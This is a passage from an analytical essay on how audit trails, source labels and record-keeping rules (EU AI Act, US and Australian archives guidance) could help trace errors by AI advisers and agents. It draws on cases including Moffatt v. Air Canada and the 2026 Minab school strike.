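Showing professionals the basis for a suggestion may not help much. In a 2023 study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients and asked for diagnoses. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When the clinicians also saw highlights marking the parts of the image the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The highlights could show that the model had relied on an irrelevant part of an X-ray, but they did little to deter clinicians from following its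 advice.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to advising a company from its files. Each consultant, all from Boston Consulting Group, had a spreadsheet and interview notes to use in advising a fictional company. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the notes changed the answer. About 84% of those who worked without AI reached the right answer, and those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and might well find the details themselves, but a better model could also give people less reason to check the notes.

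### A link that contradicted the answer

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travelers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its rules and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

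Unlike a citation to record A, this link led directly to evidence of the error. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The tribunal added that Air Canada had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot. Even if Moffatt had followed the link, he would have found two incompatible statements from the same company and no indication of which one applied. A sentence on the page identifying it as the official rule would have made the link much more useful.

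Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may not have used a language model or searched any documents, so the case is poor evidence about RAG. The ruling concerns a customer and does not bind other courts. An employer could reasonably expect a manager who approves purchases to check more than a customer does. But a company that leaves the checking to its users should not assume that a link will protect them, or that it will protect the company from liability.

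### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in wars, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combines satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and generates courses of action.

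Press accounts citing US officials say that the Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and that US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts noticed, but their findings were not in the main targeting database.

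One analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that reviewers looked at the building several times, but no one updated the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after that warning.

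Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, according to sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July 2026. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The warnings were part of the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

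If these accounts are right, the commanders never received the 2019 note that identified the actual error, and the alerts that reached the targeting platform were ignored. Those alerts showed only that the intelligence was old, not that the building had become a school. They would also have been easy to dismiss if many targets had the same alert, though nobody has published how many did. Validity labels alone may therefore not be enough. A label works better if it gives the specific reason for doubt, and if anyone who overrides it has to enter their name and an explanation.

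The lack of time to check targets was partly a choice. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock. Kaine describes the target lists as preselected, so much of the checking could have happened before the war. Some targeting experts suggest comparing targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. That could catch errors that every military database shares, because the maps come from a separate source.

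People still disagree about how much AI contributed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarizes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. These positions can be compatible, because if Maven accurately displayed an old label from a military database, the software worked as designed and still passed on the error.

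The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. An officer from outside US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly submitted an initial report in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that officials would withhold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Initial military reviews had indicated within a week of the strike that the US was responsible, but as of early July nobody had ordered the usual next step, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review.

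A public trail could settle several of the disputed facts:

- which record identified the building as military, and when someone last verified it
- whether the person who approved the strike saw an alert, and who overrode it
- whether software proposed the school or only displayed a target that people had already chosen
- how long anyone spent reviewing it

The trail could not establish whether the commanders would have stopped if they had seen the 2019 note, or whether relying on intelligence that old was lawful. Some of the trail would have to stay secret, but about two dozen senators have asked for an unclassified account. Even within the military, CNN's sources said, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

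### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has logging duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only advises on laptop purchases would not normally be covered. These are the duties that matter most here:

| Article | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data for training, validating and testing a model must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | The files that an agent searches later are not training data |
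| 12 | The system must automatically log events | For most systems, the article does not specify that logs include each passage read |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) must keep logs under their control for at least six months | An error may surface later |
| 26 | Deployers must appoint competent overseers and make sure that input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative | The article does not mention whether the data are current |

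The Act's definition of input data includes data that a system acquires for itself, so it probably covers records that an agent retrieves. An expired rule is arguably not "relevant" to a present-day decision. If courts agree, Article 26 would require a company using a high-risk agent to keep expired rules out of its input data.

The original 2024 text applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A company therefore needs the amended text to tell whether the duties bind a particular system today.

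Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a 2026 memorandum to federal agencies, whether an agency must keep AI materials depends on how it uses them. An agency may create a federal record by relying on AI output for a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system, but not just by using an AI platform. An audit trail becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation, but one left in the AI system is not necessarily a record.

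This makes sense for abandoned research questions, but it can make errors harder to trace. When an agency deletes a record, nobody knows whether an investigator may later need it. The memorandum also allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency could therefore keep a final report and, within the rules, discard the AI draft it came from, even though the draft might have helped show the source of a mistake. The memorandum describes five common uses (research, summaries, drafts, meeting notes and revisions), none of which involves an agent that takes actions by itself.

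The National Archives of Australia addresses AI agents in guidance updated in September 2026, but says it has no specific rules for their records yet. It says agencies have a greater need to keep evidence of an agent's actions and the instructions that direct it, because agents can act autonomously. For AI built into business systems that make or inform decisions, agencies may also need to keep the inputs, source data and audit logs.

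It recommends that agencies filing AI-generated content without human review mark it as AI-generated and unconfirmed. On record E, the minute that the purchasing agent wrote about the laptops, this label would give the next agent or overseer a reason to check what the minute was based on. For public chatbots, the New Zealand Government suggests that agencies may need to keep a sample of conversations, the source material behind the answers and documentation of how staff oversee the system. The source material would let an investigator find out whether a wrong answer came from the chatbot or from the page it used.

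All these rules concern keeping evidence. They make it more likely that a trail exists, but hardly any require the labels that would show that a rule is out of date.

### Cost, privacy and volume

The National Archives of Australia warns that storing too many AI records raises costs, prolongs the exposure of sensitive information, slows down freedom-of-information requests and makes authoritative records harder to find. Agents could also have more trouble finding authoritative records if the stored conversations end up in a search index. Under the Archives' guidance, most logs of prompts and responses are low-value material that agencies can destroy once they no longer need it.

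Detailed trails create a privacy risk. If a personnel agent's log stores a copy of every passage the agent read, any confidential complaint among them will also be in the log, which may have different access rules. A company can reduce this risk by logging an identifier and a hash for each version of a record instead of the text, but its filing system must then keep the old versions, or the log will point to text that no longer exists.

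A large organization can easily afford to store the trails. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that a US government purchasing program for AI had over 3.4 million users in May. Five requests a day from each user would produce 17 million trails daily. If each trail held ten passages of about 2,000 characters, the text would take up roughly 340 gigabytes a day. But reading them all, at five minutes per trail, would occupy about 177,000 people working eight hours a day.

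People can therefore read only a small share of trails, and an organization has to choose which. A payment above a certain size, an action that is hard to reverse, or a record with a missing end date or a known conflict would each be a good reason to have someone check before the agent proceeds. For routine requests, reviewing a random sample would give some idea of what these rules miss. The organization should keep the trails of consequential decisions for as long as anyone can challenge those decisions, which may be well over six months. It can delete most others much sooner, provided it can suspend deletion when someone reports a problem.
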